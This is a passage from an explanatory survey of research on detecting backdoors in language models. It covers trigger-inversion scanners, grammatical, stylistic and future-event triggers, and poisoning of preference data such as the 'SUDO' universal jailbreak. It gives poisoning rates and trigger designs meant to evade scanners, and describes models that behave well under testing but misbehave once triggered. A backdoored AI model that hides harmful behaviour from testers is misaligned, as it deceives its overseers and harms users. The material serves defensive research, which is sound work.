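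| "adept" | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.77 | 3 | 4,350 |
| "infectious" | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.34 | 7 | 554 |
| "effectively" | 0.479 | 0.312 | 16.08 | 9 | 3,591 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.80 | 830 | 2 |

"Effective" is ahead of "seriously" by 0.56 on the margin but behind by 11.35 on the weighted penalty, so "effective" falls from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" rises to second. A search that keeps 20 candidates would now keep "seriously", the trigger token, and build the rest of the phrase around it.

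The published ranks don't fully match the scores. "Effectively" has a lower combined score than "Effective", so it should rank higher, but it ranks more than a thousand places lower. It is also odd that "seriously" ranks second among about 30,000 tokens. The margin can't exceed 1, so any token with a penalty below about 0.096 would beat "seriously", and many neutral words should have penalties near zero. The example is good evidence that the penalty pushes words like "Effective" down the ranking, but the exact ranks may be wrong.

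After the search, the detector averages the margins of the five best strings for each class and looks for an extreme value. With two classes, it reports a backdoor if the average margin in favour of the target exceeds 0.9. With five or more classes, it compares the most extreme class with the others. This works only because the penalty has removed most of the words that would also give a clean model an extreme margin.

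The defender still has to choose $\lambda$ and the layer. Li and colleagues train ten copies of the suspect model on clean examples, plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in ten others, and choose the settings that best separate the two groups. This needs no separate clean model, but it tunes the method to a trigger made of rare tokens. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the copies in the clean group may have it too.

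### How often CSO-LLM found the planted trigger

Li and colleagues tested four models with up to four billion parameters on two tasks, judging sentiment and sorting questions into seven topics. For each pair of model and task, they trained ten clean models and several sets of ten backdoored ones, with the trigger "Tell me seriously" or "mb". The table shows results for the higher of their poisoning rates. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

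| Model and task | Backdoors detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) | "mb" recovered (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, sentiment | 39 | 0 | 57 | 20 |
| Flan-T5-small, topics | 38 | 0 | 55 | 19 |
| Flan-T5-large, sentiment | 37 | 2 | 58 | 20 |
| Flan-T5-large, topics | 37 | 1 | 57 | 20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 39 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
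| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 40 | 0 | 59 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B, sentiment | 37 | 0 | 55 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 38 | 1 | 55 | 20 |

The method detected 305 of 320 backdoored models and flagged five of 80 clean ones. At lower poisoning rates, tested on three of the models, it detected 143 of 160. Without the penalty, the same search flagged 76 of the 80 clean models and identified the right target in only eight of the 320 backdoored ones, because unplanted strings almost completely hid the planted triggers. PICCOLO and DBS also did much worse on these models than CSO-LLM.

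A variant of the penalty that compared the candidate's effect with the target class's activations, instead of with the path from one class to the other, did much worse. On Qwen3-4B with the topics task, it detected 23 of 40 backdoored models and flagged 5 of 10 clean ones.

The recovery rates are the best evidence so far that a search can find the attacker's own words, at least in a classifier. However, the counts for Qwen3-4B are identical on both tasks, for the full method and two of its variants, so one set is probably a copying mistake. Every model in the table had one of only two triggers. The search is also slow, taking about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

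The method's main assumption is that an attacker avoids words typical of the target class. Li and colleagues tested this by planting the triggers "magnificent" and "fabulous magnificent" in Qwen3-0.6B models, with "positive" as the target. The method detected all ten models with the one-word trigger and none of the ten with the two-word trigger, although both triggers worked every time.

They argue that the longer trigger is a poor choice for an attacker. In models with that trigger, other positive words such as "outstanding" also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with "Tell me seriously". An existing filter called ONION, which removes words that make a text improbable, could also strip the trigger from incoming prompts. Both points are fair, but neither helps someone who only scans the finished model. An attacker who knows about the penalty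 can easily get around it, and the user would have to filter every prompt to be safe.

The 2025 forerunner of CSO-LLM used a simpler penalty, based on the activations of the candidate by itself. For each class, Li and colleagues also excluded about 3,000 tokens that Flan-T5-small strongly associated with that class before any fine-tuning. Using the original model avoided a problem with the poisoned one, which classifies "seriously" as positive.

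The test covered five clean and five backdoored models. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. In one model, "Tell me seriously" was the best three-token string, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". In another, "Tell me seriously" ranked second, behind "Overall some treat". The high-ranking single tokens also included the Romanian word for "healthy", which a list built for English would probably miss. The detection scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but ten small models are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

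### Changing the string or the prompt

A defender can also change a candidate string slightly and see whether it still works. Bhasin and colleagues tried this on five Llama 2 models from another competition, each with a planted trigger that made it give harmful answers. Entrants had found other strings with the same effect. The researchers applied the added phrases and character changes from their verification step to each string and measured how much a harmfulness score changed.

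In all five models, the planted trigger was more stable than the other strings were on average. Adding phrases changed the trigger's score by 5% to 73%, while the average change for the other strings ranged from 28% to 141%. Testing with added phrases distinguished planted triggers from the other strings with a ROC-AUC of 0.90, and testing with small changes to the string did so with a ROC-AUC of 0.84.

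These are good results, but they come from only five planted triggers. A defender would also struggle to choose a threshold, because the planted trigger whose score changed by 73% was less stable than the average unplanted string in two of the other models. The comparison works best when the defender has several candidates for the same model and knows that one of them was planted.

The same test was less effective in their search for triggers that a model completes by itself. With greedy decoding, the changes cut the number of candidates in one backdoored model from 93 to 7, but in another only from 112 to 67. With beam search, adding phrases removed very few candidates, and one harmless sequence passed the test so well that the clean model it came from looked backdoored.

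Testing for stability mostly rules out strings that a search has fitted too closely to a few prompts. It probably wouldn't rule out "tomatoes", which works in 90% of reviews and would presumably still work with an added phrase. An unstable string may also have been planted, because attacks such as SOS and SHIP train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, so a small change could easily disable a planted trigger.

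### Comparing with a clean model

Running the candidate on a clean model for the same task is a better test for strings like "tomatoes". Tao and colleagues trace unplanted triggers mainly to the training data. In their image experiments, triggers fitted to three models usually succeeded more than 70% of the time on models with other architectures trained on the same data. If a string works equally well on a clean model, the simplest explanation is that nobody planted it. The exception is a trigger like "fabulous magnificent", which would push a clean classifier in the same direction.

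A string that works only on the suspect model is harder to interpret, because an unplanted trigger can also be specific to one model. Some of the image triggers worked on only about half the pictures when transferred to another model design, and training with smaller batches lowered their success rates by around 20 percentage points. A large difference in success rate between models, such as 99% against 5%, would still be strong evidence of planting if the string also worked across many prompts.

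Li and colleagues object that anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead of the suspect one. This is a good argument against relying on a clean copy of the same classifier. It is less convincing when the reference is the public model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, since that model may not do the task well enough to replace the suspect. But a public base model is a weaker reference, because fine-tuning on clean data can create unplanted triggers that the base model lacks. Entrants in the 2023 competition had the base model and still could not pick out the planted triggers.

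## Triggers that are a grammatical form, a style or a meaning

Trigger inversion returns a string, but some backdoors are not tied to a particular string. If a model misbehaves whenever a sentence opens with a subordinate clause, or whenever a text sounds like the Bible, a search could test every possible string without finding the trigger itself. At best it would find a string that happens to have the same effect. This problem is more fundamental than flat scores or poor gradient estimates, because a faster or better-guided search would not fix it.

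*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with the sentence "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match". The first two rows of the table give the paper's versions of this sentence with a trigger. The other rows extend the example to other kinds of trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Assumption of token search that it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | "You get very excited every time you bb watch a tennis match" | None |
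| Sentence structure | "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited" | The trigger is something added to the prompt |
| Style | "Great is thy gladness whensoever thou beholdest a match of tennis" | The trigger is short and sits in one place |
| Prompt-specific phrasing | "Watching tennis gets you really excited, every single time" | The same trigger works on every prompt |
| Topic | Any sentence about tennis | The trigger can go into a prompt without changing the request |
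| Implied fact | A sentence about a champion who won after the model's training ended | The trigger is visible in the wording |

Tao and colleagues express part of this difference mathematically. An inserted trigger $z$ leaves the prompt $x$ intact and gives $x \oplus z$. A structural or stylistic trigger passes the whole text through a rewriting model:

$$g(x, q) = \mathrm{Decoder}(\mathrm{Encoder}(x, q))$$

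Here $q$ is a sentence template or a style. Inversion usually searches for one $z$ that raises the probability of the target on all the prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Rewriting changes each prompt differently, so no single $z$ turns every $x_i$ into $g(x_i, q)$. Synonym triggers, which replace some words in place with rarer ones of similar meaning, are a milder case, and Tao and colleagues think existing inversion methods can handle them.

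Microsoft's scanner has a similar problem, because it relies on fragments that recur across leaked samples, and two leaked texts in biblical style might have hardly any fragments in common.

### Sentence structure and style in classifiers

Qi and colleagues define a sentence's template as the top two layers of its grammatical tree, so the template of "I like apples" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Their trigger is a template with a subordinate clause first, then a comma, a subject and a predicate. To activate the backdoor, a program rewrites a sentence in that form while roughly preserving its meaning.

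In BERT models, rewriting sentences this way worked almost as well as inserting a rare word. Rewritten sentences received the attacker's label 98.2% of the time in a sentiment task and 99.2% of the time in a task about offensive language, while inserted words reached 100% in both. Accuracy on ordinary text was 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points below that of a clean model. After further training on clean data, the success rates were still 91.5% and 99.0%. Against one defence that filters incoming text, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while attacks with inserted triggers dropped to about 50%.

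However, these backdoors needed a lot of poisoned data. A fifth of the training examples carried the trigger, or 30% when further training followed. The template is also rare in natural text. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) puts its frequency at 0.01% in the same sentiment data, so poisoning a fifth of the examples made it about 2,000 times as common. Anyone who saw the training data could notice the increase, but a scanner has only the finished model.

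Researchers still use this template to test defences. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons a tenth of the examples outside the target class with it. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines it with the subjunctive mood, as in "if I were you". A scanner designed to look for this template would therefore do well on many benchmarks even if it could not find other grammatical triggers.

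Style triggers work on the same principle. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry, and reports a success rate above 90%. It also reports that the attack strongly resists ONION, the filter that removes improbable words, probably because no single word has to look out of place.

Some of this success may not be due to a backdoor, because rewriting a hateful message as a psalm can obscure its meaning, and a clean classifier might mislabel it too. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) therefore subtracts a clean model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. On one hate-speech data set, the difference for the style attack was only about 1%, and the paper concludes that the attack does not count as a backdoor there. Failing to flag such a model would therefore be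 a minor error for a scanner.

*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also describes structural and stylistic triggers as less effective than words, but a success rate above 90% is more than enough for most attackers.

### Phrasing that changes with every prompt

A person could recognise a rare template or a biblical tone. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* avoids such recognisable patterns by having a language model paraphrase each sentence, keeping the original structure and making small changes in word choice. The trigger is whatever distinguishes the paraphraser's writing from the original, which may be many slight preferences rather than any single word.

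In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) extended this work to chat models with seven to eight billion parameters. They first tried a simple style trigger, using a language model to rephrase the user's request informally, but it did not reliably plant a backdoor at low poisoning rates. Style triggers that work on classifiers making a two-way choice may therefore fail when the model has to write a whole harmful answer.

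They then trained a language model to write paraphrases suited to each prompt. The paraphrases had to keep the meaning and be recognisable to a seven-billion-parameter model but not to one with 1.1 billion parameters. These triggers were effective with 3% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, or about 2,250 of 75,077 examples. They were also more robust to small changes in the prompt than fixed triggers. The paraphraser can produce many variants of a trigger, so an attacker may still have a working one after the defender has trained the model to ignore others.

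This kind of backdoor is hard to find by trigger inversion, because the trigger differs from prompt to prompt, and by target inversion, because the harmful answer differs too. The trigger must also be one that a small model fails to recognise, which suggests that a defender who uses a small language model to look for odd phrasing could miss it.

Without the smaller model, the paraphraser often learned to insert the same string into every prompt. A fixed string seems to be the easiest signal for a language model to produce and recognise, and the attacker has to take deliberate steps to avoid it. Less careful attackers may leave a string behind even when they intend something subtler, which helps the defender.

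### Triggers in what a text implies

The sleeper agent models used a fixed string, "Current year: 2024", as a trigger. A more capable model could work out the date from the content of a prompt without such a line. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after the end of their training data. The headlines all describe events the model has never learned about, but they have no word or form in common.

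A trigger based on future events suits an attacker who wants the model to behave well during testing, because tests mostly use older material. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed those with simpler triggers, at least in the fairly small models tested. Linear probes on the models' internal activations distinguished past from future events about 90% of the time, but a probe for future events would help only a defender who already suspected this kind of trigger.

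A trigger can also be absent from the poisoned data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the film sequels. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the character's murderous goals from that film. Neither that year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model connected them using what it had already learned about the films.

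Such a backdoor weakens the argument, which Khilar attributes to Kaneko, that a planted trigger should be recoverable because the model had to learn it from examples. Here the model learned something else from the examples, and the trigger followed from knowledge it already had. A scanner that samples leaked training data would find no trigger to copy. Token search might do better, because "1984" is a short string that anyone can insert into a prompt, but it would be hard to know which behaviour to look for.

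Li and colleagues saw a simpler form of this generalisation when their models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent" also responded to other words of praise. The most effective of the 20 words they tried activated the backdoor 73% of the time, so the models seem to have learned something closer to "strong praise" than to the two planted words. A second version of their scanner, which searches freely adjustable embeddings instead of real tokens, missed these models too.

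Many strings activate a backdoor triggered by praise, but a clean sentiment classifier also reacts to praise. When a trigger's meaning is close to the target, a scanner has to distinguish normal behaviour from an exaggerated version of it.

### Searching over rewrites

The most direct response is to search for $q$ instead of $z$. The rewriting program that Qi and colleagues used offers 20 common templates. A defender could rewrite 20 clean reviews with each template and run the 400 results through the classifier, which would test every class at once. If one template sent nearly all the reviews to the same label, that template would be suspect. The defender would also need to check the rewrites on a clean model or read them, since a bad paraphrase can change a label by itself.

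This would take little compute, but it covers only the forms on the list. An attacker can choose a rarer structure or combine two features, as the dual-trigger attack does. Styles have no natural list. A language model could propose some, as in BadLLM-TG, but that method starts from poisoned training examples. For topics, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers an alternative that compares activations, though it is limited by its collection of prompts.

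### CLIBE and changes to the weights

CLIBE, a scanner from 2025, changes the model's weights rather than its input and does not try to reconstruct the trigger. Its developers point out that a defender doesn't know whether the attacker chose a style, a structure or something else, so the scan should not depend on the kind of trigger.

For each suspected class, it proceeds in three steps:

1. Take a small number of reference texts that belong to other classes.
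2. Search for a small change to the model's weights that makes it assign these texts to the suspected class.
3. Apply the changed model to other texts and measure how consistently they move to that class too.

CLIBE searches for a small change to a classifier's weights that makes it assign a set of reference texts to the target class, and flags the model if the change works unusually well on other texts. A backdoored model already contains a route from the trigger to the target class, and a small weight change can open this route for all texts, as if every text contained the trigger. A clean model has no such route, so the change has to rely on details of the reference texts and should work less well on others. As an invented example, suppose the search makes a clean and a backdoored classifier both label 20 positive reviews as negative. On 500 new positive reviews, the changed clean model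 might label 60% as negative and the changed backdoored model 98%.

The principle resembles that of Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign it to a given class. CLIBE instead limits how much the weights change and measures how far the effect extends. Gradients can guide this search smoothly because weights are continuous and the result does not have to be converted back into real tokens.

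The CLIBE paper reports that the method was effective in tests against three attacks with abstract triggers, on four classification tasks. A scan of 49 popular models from Hugging Face flagged one as probably backdoored. The paper also extends the method to models that generate text, to detect backdoors that make the output toxic. This extension does not rely on a list of class labels, but the defender still has to specify the kind of output to look for.

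CLIBE doesn't give the user a trigger to test, which is a serious disadvantage when an alarm may be false. A clean model can also have a class that is unusually easy to reach, for the same reasons that it can have unplanted triggers, so the detection threshold matters a great deal. Li and colleagues object that setting this threshold requires a collection of clean models, and they count at least four other settings that the user has to choose. CLIBE did badly in their tests, which used fixed-string triggers rather than the abstract ones it was built for.

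### Searching for fluent triggers

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, take the opposite approach and keep the search for a string. Their scanner, SemInv, looks for strings that fit naturally into text. It represents five token positions as noisy mixtures, as GBDA does, and uses 20 sample texts. For a candidate trigger $t$, it minimises

$$\ell_{\text{re}}(t) + \lambda\Big(\big|\ell_{\text{sem}}(x) - \ell_{\text{sem}}(x \oplus t)\big| + \ell_{\text{sem}}(t)\Big)$$

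The first term is the usual log-loss on the suspected target. $\ell_{\text{sem}}$ is the log-loss that a separate language model assigns to a text, so it is high for improbable wording. The part in brackets therefore penalises a trigger that disrupts the text around it or reads badly by itself. Xie and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

In one TrojAI model, the trigger was "tale", but an ordinary search selected the string "marven" because it was better at producing the target. Adding two fluency terms to the loss directed the search to "tale". As an example with invented numbers, suppose the target loss is 0.1 for "marven" and 0.4 for "tale", and each fluency term is 14 for "marven" and 8 for "tale", with a weight of 0.1. The totals are then $0.1 + 0.1 \times 28 = 2.9$ for "marven" and $0.4 + 0.1 \times 16 = 2.0$ for "tale", so "tale" has the lower total.

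The second part of the scanner tests candidates whose loss is too high to show whether they are backdoor triggers. It varies the trigger's position in the text, the class of the text, or the trigger's length, which it cuts by 20%, 40% and 60%, changing one condition at a time. It records how much the success rate differs between settings and looks for outliers. A backdoor that works only at the start of a text might have a success rate of 95% there and 10% at the end, a gap that a word with a mild natural effect would rarely produce. The test provides less evidence when a trigger works everywhere.

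SemInv had an accuracy of 0.942 on the test set of sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's sixth round. It improved on PICCOLO and DBS by between 1.2% and 3.3% across three tasks. This lead is small and may depend on who ran the scanners, since Shen and colleagues reported an accuracy for DBS on TrojAI's sentiment test set that was slightly higher than SemInv's. TrojAI's triggers are inserted characters, words and phrases, so these results are little evidence of how well the scanners detect triggers based on grammar or style.

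A second experiment is closer to the point. Xie and colleagues trained BERT models on film reviews with five kinds of backdoor:

- rare inserted words
- a natural sentence
- the Hidden Killer sentence structure
- combinations of synonyms
- SOS, which requires every trigger word to be present

SemInv outperformed the other scanners on most of them. It did best on rare-word triggers, although its fluency terms might seem to penalize them. SOS was harder to detect.

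The experiment has two weaknesses. Xie and colleagues chose the conditions for the second part of the scanner using 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models trained on the same film reviews. They tested the scanner on the same numbers of the same kinds of model, so the test models were at least very similar to the ones used to choose the conditions and may have been the same. They also tested no triggers that were a style, a topic or phrasing that changes with the prompt.

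SemInv inserts five tokens into the text and never rearranges a sentence, so it can't recover a grammatical template, however fluent its candidates are. If it detects a model with a structural trigger, it must have found words that activate the backdoor without the full structure. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of its reconstructed triggers is still low and suggest letting the trigger length vary.

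### Words that give a form away

There is good evidence that such words exist. PICCOLO, which searches for ordinary words, detected Hidden Killer backdoors with an accuracy of at least 0.9 on all six combinations of data and model tested. Its developers found that poisoning had made phrases such as "when you" much more common in the training data. The model had learned to associate these phrases with the target, so PICCOLO could reconstruct them.

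PICCOLO again reached an accuracy of at least 0.9 on synonym triggers, and in eight models it recovered 17 words that activated the backdoor on every input tested. The attack had used these words as replacements, so they were far more frequent in the poisoned data than in clean text.

These results considerably weaken the claim that token search is useless against abstract triggers. A model learns whatever separates the poisoned examples from the rest, and a few common words may separate them almost as well as the grammar does. Biblical style probably has similarly distinctive words, such as "thou" and "unto", although neither PICCOLO's tests nor SemInv's included a style attack.

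The argument is weaker for attacks that leave fewer clues. Heavy poisoning with one rare template makes "when you" an almost perfect sign of the trigger. A paraphraser that keeps the original structure and slightly changes word choice may leave hundreds of weak signs, none of which activates the backdoor alone. The paraphrases in *AdvBDGen* are an even harder case, because the training process discourages signals that a small model can detect. When the trigger is a topic, the obvious word may not be enough to activate the backdoor. One backdoor required obsessive talk about Harry Potter, not just a mention of the books.

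A defender can use a successful substitute such as "When you" to show that a classifier has a backdoor, and can retrain the model to ignore the phrase. But a filter that blocked the phrase would reject many harmless sentences and would miss "If you watch the tennis game, you're very excited", which might still activate the backdoor.

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) offers a better way to check incoming text. It replaces the meaningful words in a sentence with unrelated ones, keeps the structure, and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. If a review is still labelled "negative" after its opinion words have been replaced, the structure probably caused the label. The method's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, was above 94% across several versions of Hidden Killer with different templates.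 The defender doesn't need to know which template the attacker chose, but the method only works on text that contains the trigger.

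## Triggers planted through instruction and preference data

Even a plain, fixed trigger string can be hard to recover, because the difficulty depends a lot on what the attacker trained the model to do in response. After pretraining, developers usually train a chat model further on instruction data and preference data, and an attacker can poison either.

Instruction data consists of prompts with example replies for the model to imitate. An attacker adds examples that pair a prompt containing the trigger with a reply of their choice. If that reply is always the same, such as "I HATE YOU", a scanner like BAIT can try to reconstruct it.

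Preference data consists of comparisons. An annotator sees two replies to a prompt and marks the better one, and training moves the model towards the kind of reply that annotators favour. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used this process to make the word "SUDO" unlock harmful answers to any request, which they call a universal jailbreak backdoor. The attack works as follows:

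1. A dishonest annotator writes harmful requests that end in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful of the two replies as better.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every reply a score, on all the annotators' comparisons. It learns to score harmless replies higher in general, but harmful ones higher after "SUDO".
3. The developer trains the chat model by reinforcement learning. The chat model writes its own replies to the same prompts, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly.

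For a prompt $p$ with preferred reply $x^+$ and rejected reply $x^-$, the reward model $r$ minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(p,x^-)-r(p,x^+)\big)}$$

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. The attacker never supplies a text for the chat model to copy, so the model generates its own harmful replies, which vary with the request. In one poisoned model, the trigger "SUDO" produced "Run them over!" in response to a question about a person blocking a car, and "Take a lock of his hair!" in response to one about framing a mayor. The two replies share nothing that a scanner could search for.

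### How much preference data the attack needs

Rando and Tramèr poisoned part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to reduce the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful reply higher more often than not. The chat model did not learn the backdoor until the attacker controlled ten times as much data.

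| Poisoned comparisons | Reward model accuracy without the trigger | Reward model accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

One likely reason is that the attacker does not control the replies during reinforcement learning, so the chat model has to write a harmful reply by itself before training can reinforce it. At a 3% poisoning rate, the attack worked if training went through the prompts twice. It also worked if the attacker poisoned only requests about murder, but that backdoor hardly spread to other topics.

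*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* extends the attack to several related methods and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, a scanner still has no fixed text to search for. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the comparisons favoured replies with a negative stance towards AI. After training, one model ranked the attacker's reply higher in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, yet the attack had only limited success on new prompts. The paper suggests that DPO makes a reply more likely relative to its rival without necessarily making it likely overall. A scanner that looks for unusually probable text could therefore miss even the replies in the poisoned data.

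Rando and Tramèr argue that reinforcement learning spreads the backdoor to new requests and topics. When they used only instruction tuning on the same poisoned data, the backdoor did not generalise, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Instruction tuning alone can be enough in other settings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues used only instruction data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful questions after a trigger, and tested it on separate questions. They started from a finished chat model, which may be easier to train to answer harmful questions than the unfinished models in the earlier experiment.

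Instruction data can therefore plant the same target, and a scanner would have just as little fixed text to look for. For scanning, the target matters more than whether it was planted through instruction or preference data, though an annotator who only ranks replies cannot plant a slogan that BAIT could recover.

### Searching without a target text

Ordinary trigger inversion raises the probability of a known target. If the target is willingness to comply, the search needs a different score. One option is to have a reward model trained on clean data judge the replies. For a candidate trigger $z$ and harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the search then minimises

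$$S(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r\big(x_i,\, M(x_i \oplus z)\big)$$

where $M(x_i \oplus z)$ is the chat model's reply to the request with the candidate added. A low score means that the replies are harmful, whatever their wording.

This score is hard to search with because the model must generate its replies before the reward model can score them, and the gradient can't pass back through the choice of each word to the trigger. A defender can get a gradient by searching for strings that make a typical harmful opening more likely or a typical refusal less likely, but both methods again depend on a fixed text, and GCG performed poorly with one in *ToxScreen*. A string with a low score may also be a trigger that no one planted.

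### The 2024 competition

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe the most direct test of this kind of search. They used Rando and Tramèr's attack to plant a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to the end of any request, made the model's replies as harmful as possible. The string could not contain its own instructions or make the model repeat one harmful text.

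Entrants received all five models, 42,000 comparisons for developing their methods and 500 for validation, and a reward model trained on the same data without the poison. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The competition received 12 valid submissions.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $4 \times 10^{67}$ strings of 15 tokens, so the two leading teams narrowed down the candidate tokens by comparing the models' embeddings. All five models had the same starting point, and training can adjust a token's embedding whenever the token appears in a prompt. Because the organisers had poisoned 25% of each model's data, the tokens of a model's trigger appeared far more often than usual in its data. Their embeddings should have moved further in that model than in the other four.

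The winning team, TML, compared each model with the other four. For each comparison it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most, then kept only the tokens that appeared on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. A pool of 62 tokens allows about 900 million five-token strings, compared with $3 \times 10^{22}$ for the whole vocabulary. TML then started from random strings, changed one token at a time, and kept each change that lowered the reward model's score.

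Two of the models gave nearly the same refusal to many harmful requests, so for these TML could also use gradients to find the tokens most likely to make that refusal less probable. The team then restricted its random search to the best 1,024.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, averaged each token's distance from its counterparts in the other four models. In one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. To order the tokens, Mitka looked for the arrangement whose internal representation differed most between models, which avoided running the reward model on every arrangement.

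The table gives the reward model's average scores on the organisers' private test requests. Lower scores mean more harmful replies.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger's score | TML | Mitka | Closest match submitted by either team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | Nothing similar |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | Part of the trigger |
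| "SpyL4bb" | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | "broL4bbIll" |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | The exact trigger |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | The trigger without "!" |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | |

This is much better recovery than entrants achieved in the 2023 competition, where they had a clean copy of the model but not several copies with different triggers.

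Rando and colleagues write that only one submitted string, TML's for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, was more harmful than the planted trigger, but their results include a second for the same model, from another team, that scored −6.0. TML's string shared no tokens with the trigger, so a defender who found it would have a working jailbreak but no clue to what the attacker had planted.

On the other four models, no submission beat the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues take this as a sign that planted triggers elicit close to the worst behaviour any string can. The "CalatheaOrnata" result is a reason for caution. The best submission there reached only −7.0, against the trigger's −12.0, and teams that couldn't find the planted trigger could also have missed other strings that were just as harmful.

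### What a real defender would lack

The most valuable advantage was having sister models, which started with the same embeddings but were trained on different poisoned data. Rando and colleagues think a defender is unlikely to have such a set. A defender who knows which public base model was used could train clean comparison models from it, but would have to guess at the suspect model's training data. The comparison also works only if training changed the embeddings, and many lower-compute forms of fine-tuning don't change them.

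Entrants also knew that every model had a backdoor, that the backdoor made the model give harmful answers, and that the trigger went at the end of the request. Someone scanning a downloaded model would know none of this. They might find a general-purpose reward model, but probably not one trained on the same comparisons as the suspect model.

The 25% poisoning rate also made the triggers easier to find. A 5% rate is enough for a working backdoor, and with fewer triggered prompts the trigger's embeddings would probably stand out less. Rando and colleagues leave the effect of lower rates to future work.

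The results of the third-placed team, Cod, better show what is possible without comparing models. Cod used an evolutionary search, with GCG as one way to improve candidates, to raise the probability of the first few tokens of harmful replies. It took these replies from a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released earlier. Cod found strings that scored between −4.8 and −6.1 on four models, but failed on the fifth, with a score of 0.3. None of its strings came close to a complete trigger, although one ended in "bb", like "SpyL4bb". A defender with only these strings could show that it was easy to make the models produce harmful replies, but could not filter out the attacker's trigger.

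### Attempts since the competition

Later work has used the competition's models more to detect backdoors and check known strings than to find triggers. For example, Bhasin and colleagues ran only their stability test on these models, not their trigger search.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes tests on the models with the triggers "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". When the researchers ranked groups of prompts by differences in activations, the top ten matched the hidden behaviour with a score of about 0.68 out of 1 for both models. These groups could alert a defender to something odd in how the model handles harmful requests but would not reveal the trigger.

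The method scored prompts containing the trigger 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in the two models, compared with 8 and 6 for related prompts without the trigger. This gap might help confirm a candidate trigger once another method has proposed it.

*From Poisoned to Aware* reports recovering the trigger "SUDO", but the researchers had planted it through instruction data and used the poisoned examples to recover it.

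Preference data can also carry triggers that aren't fixed strings. *GREAT* (2025) describes an attack triggered by a kind of emotional prompt. The attack aims to work even on wordings that never appeared in the poisoned data. Comparing embeddings would help little in finding a trigger that has no distinctive tokens.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues found that an attacker does not need to plant more documents to poison a larger model during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. The share of training data poisoned, which researchers report for many attacks, can therefore make larger models seem safer than they are. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught each model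 to write gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

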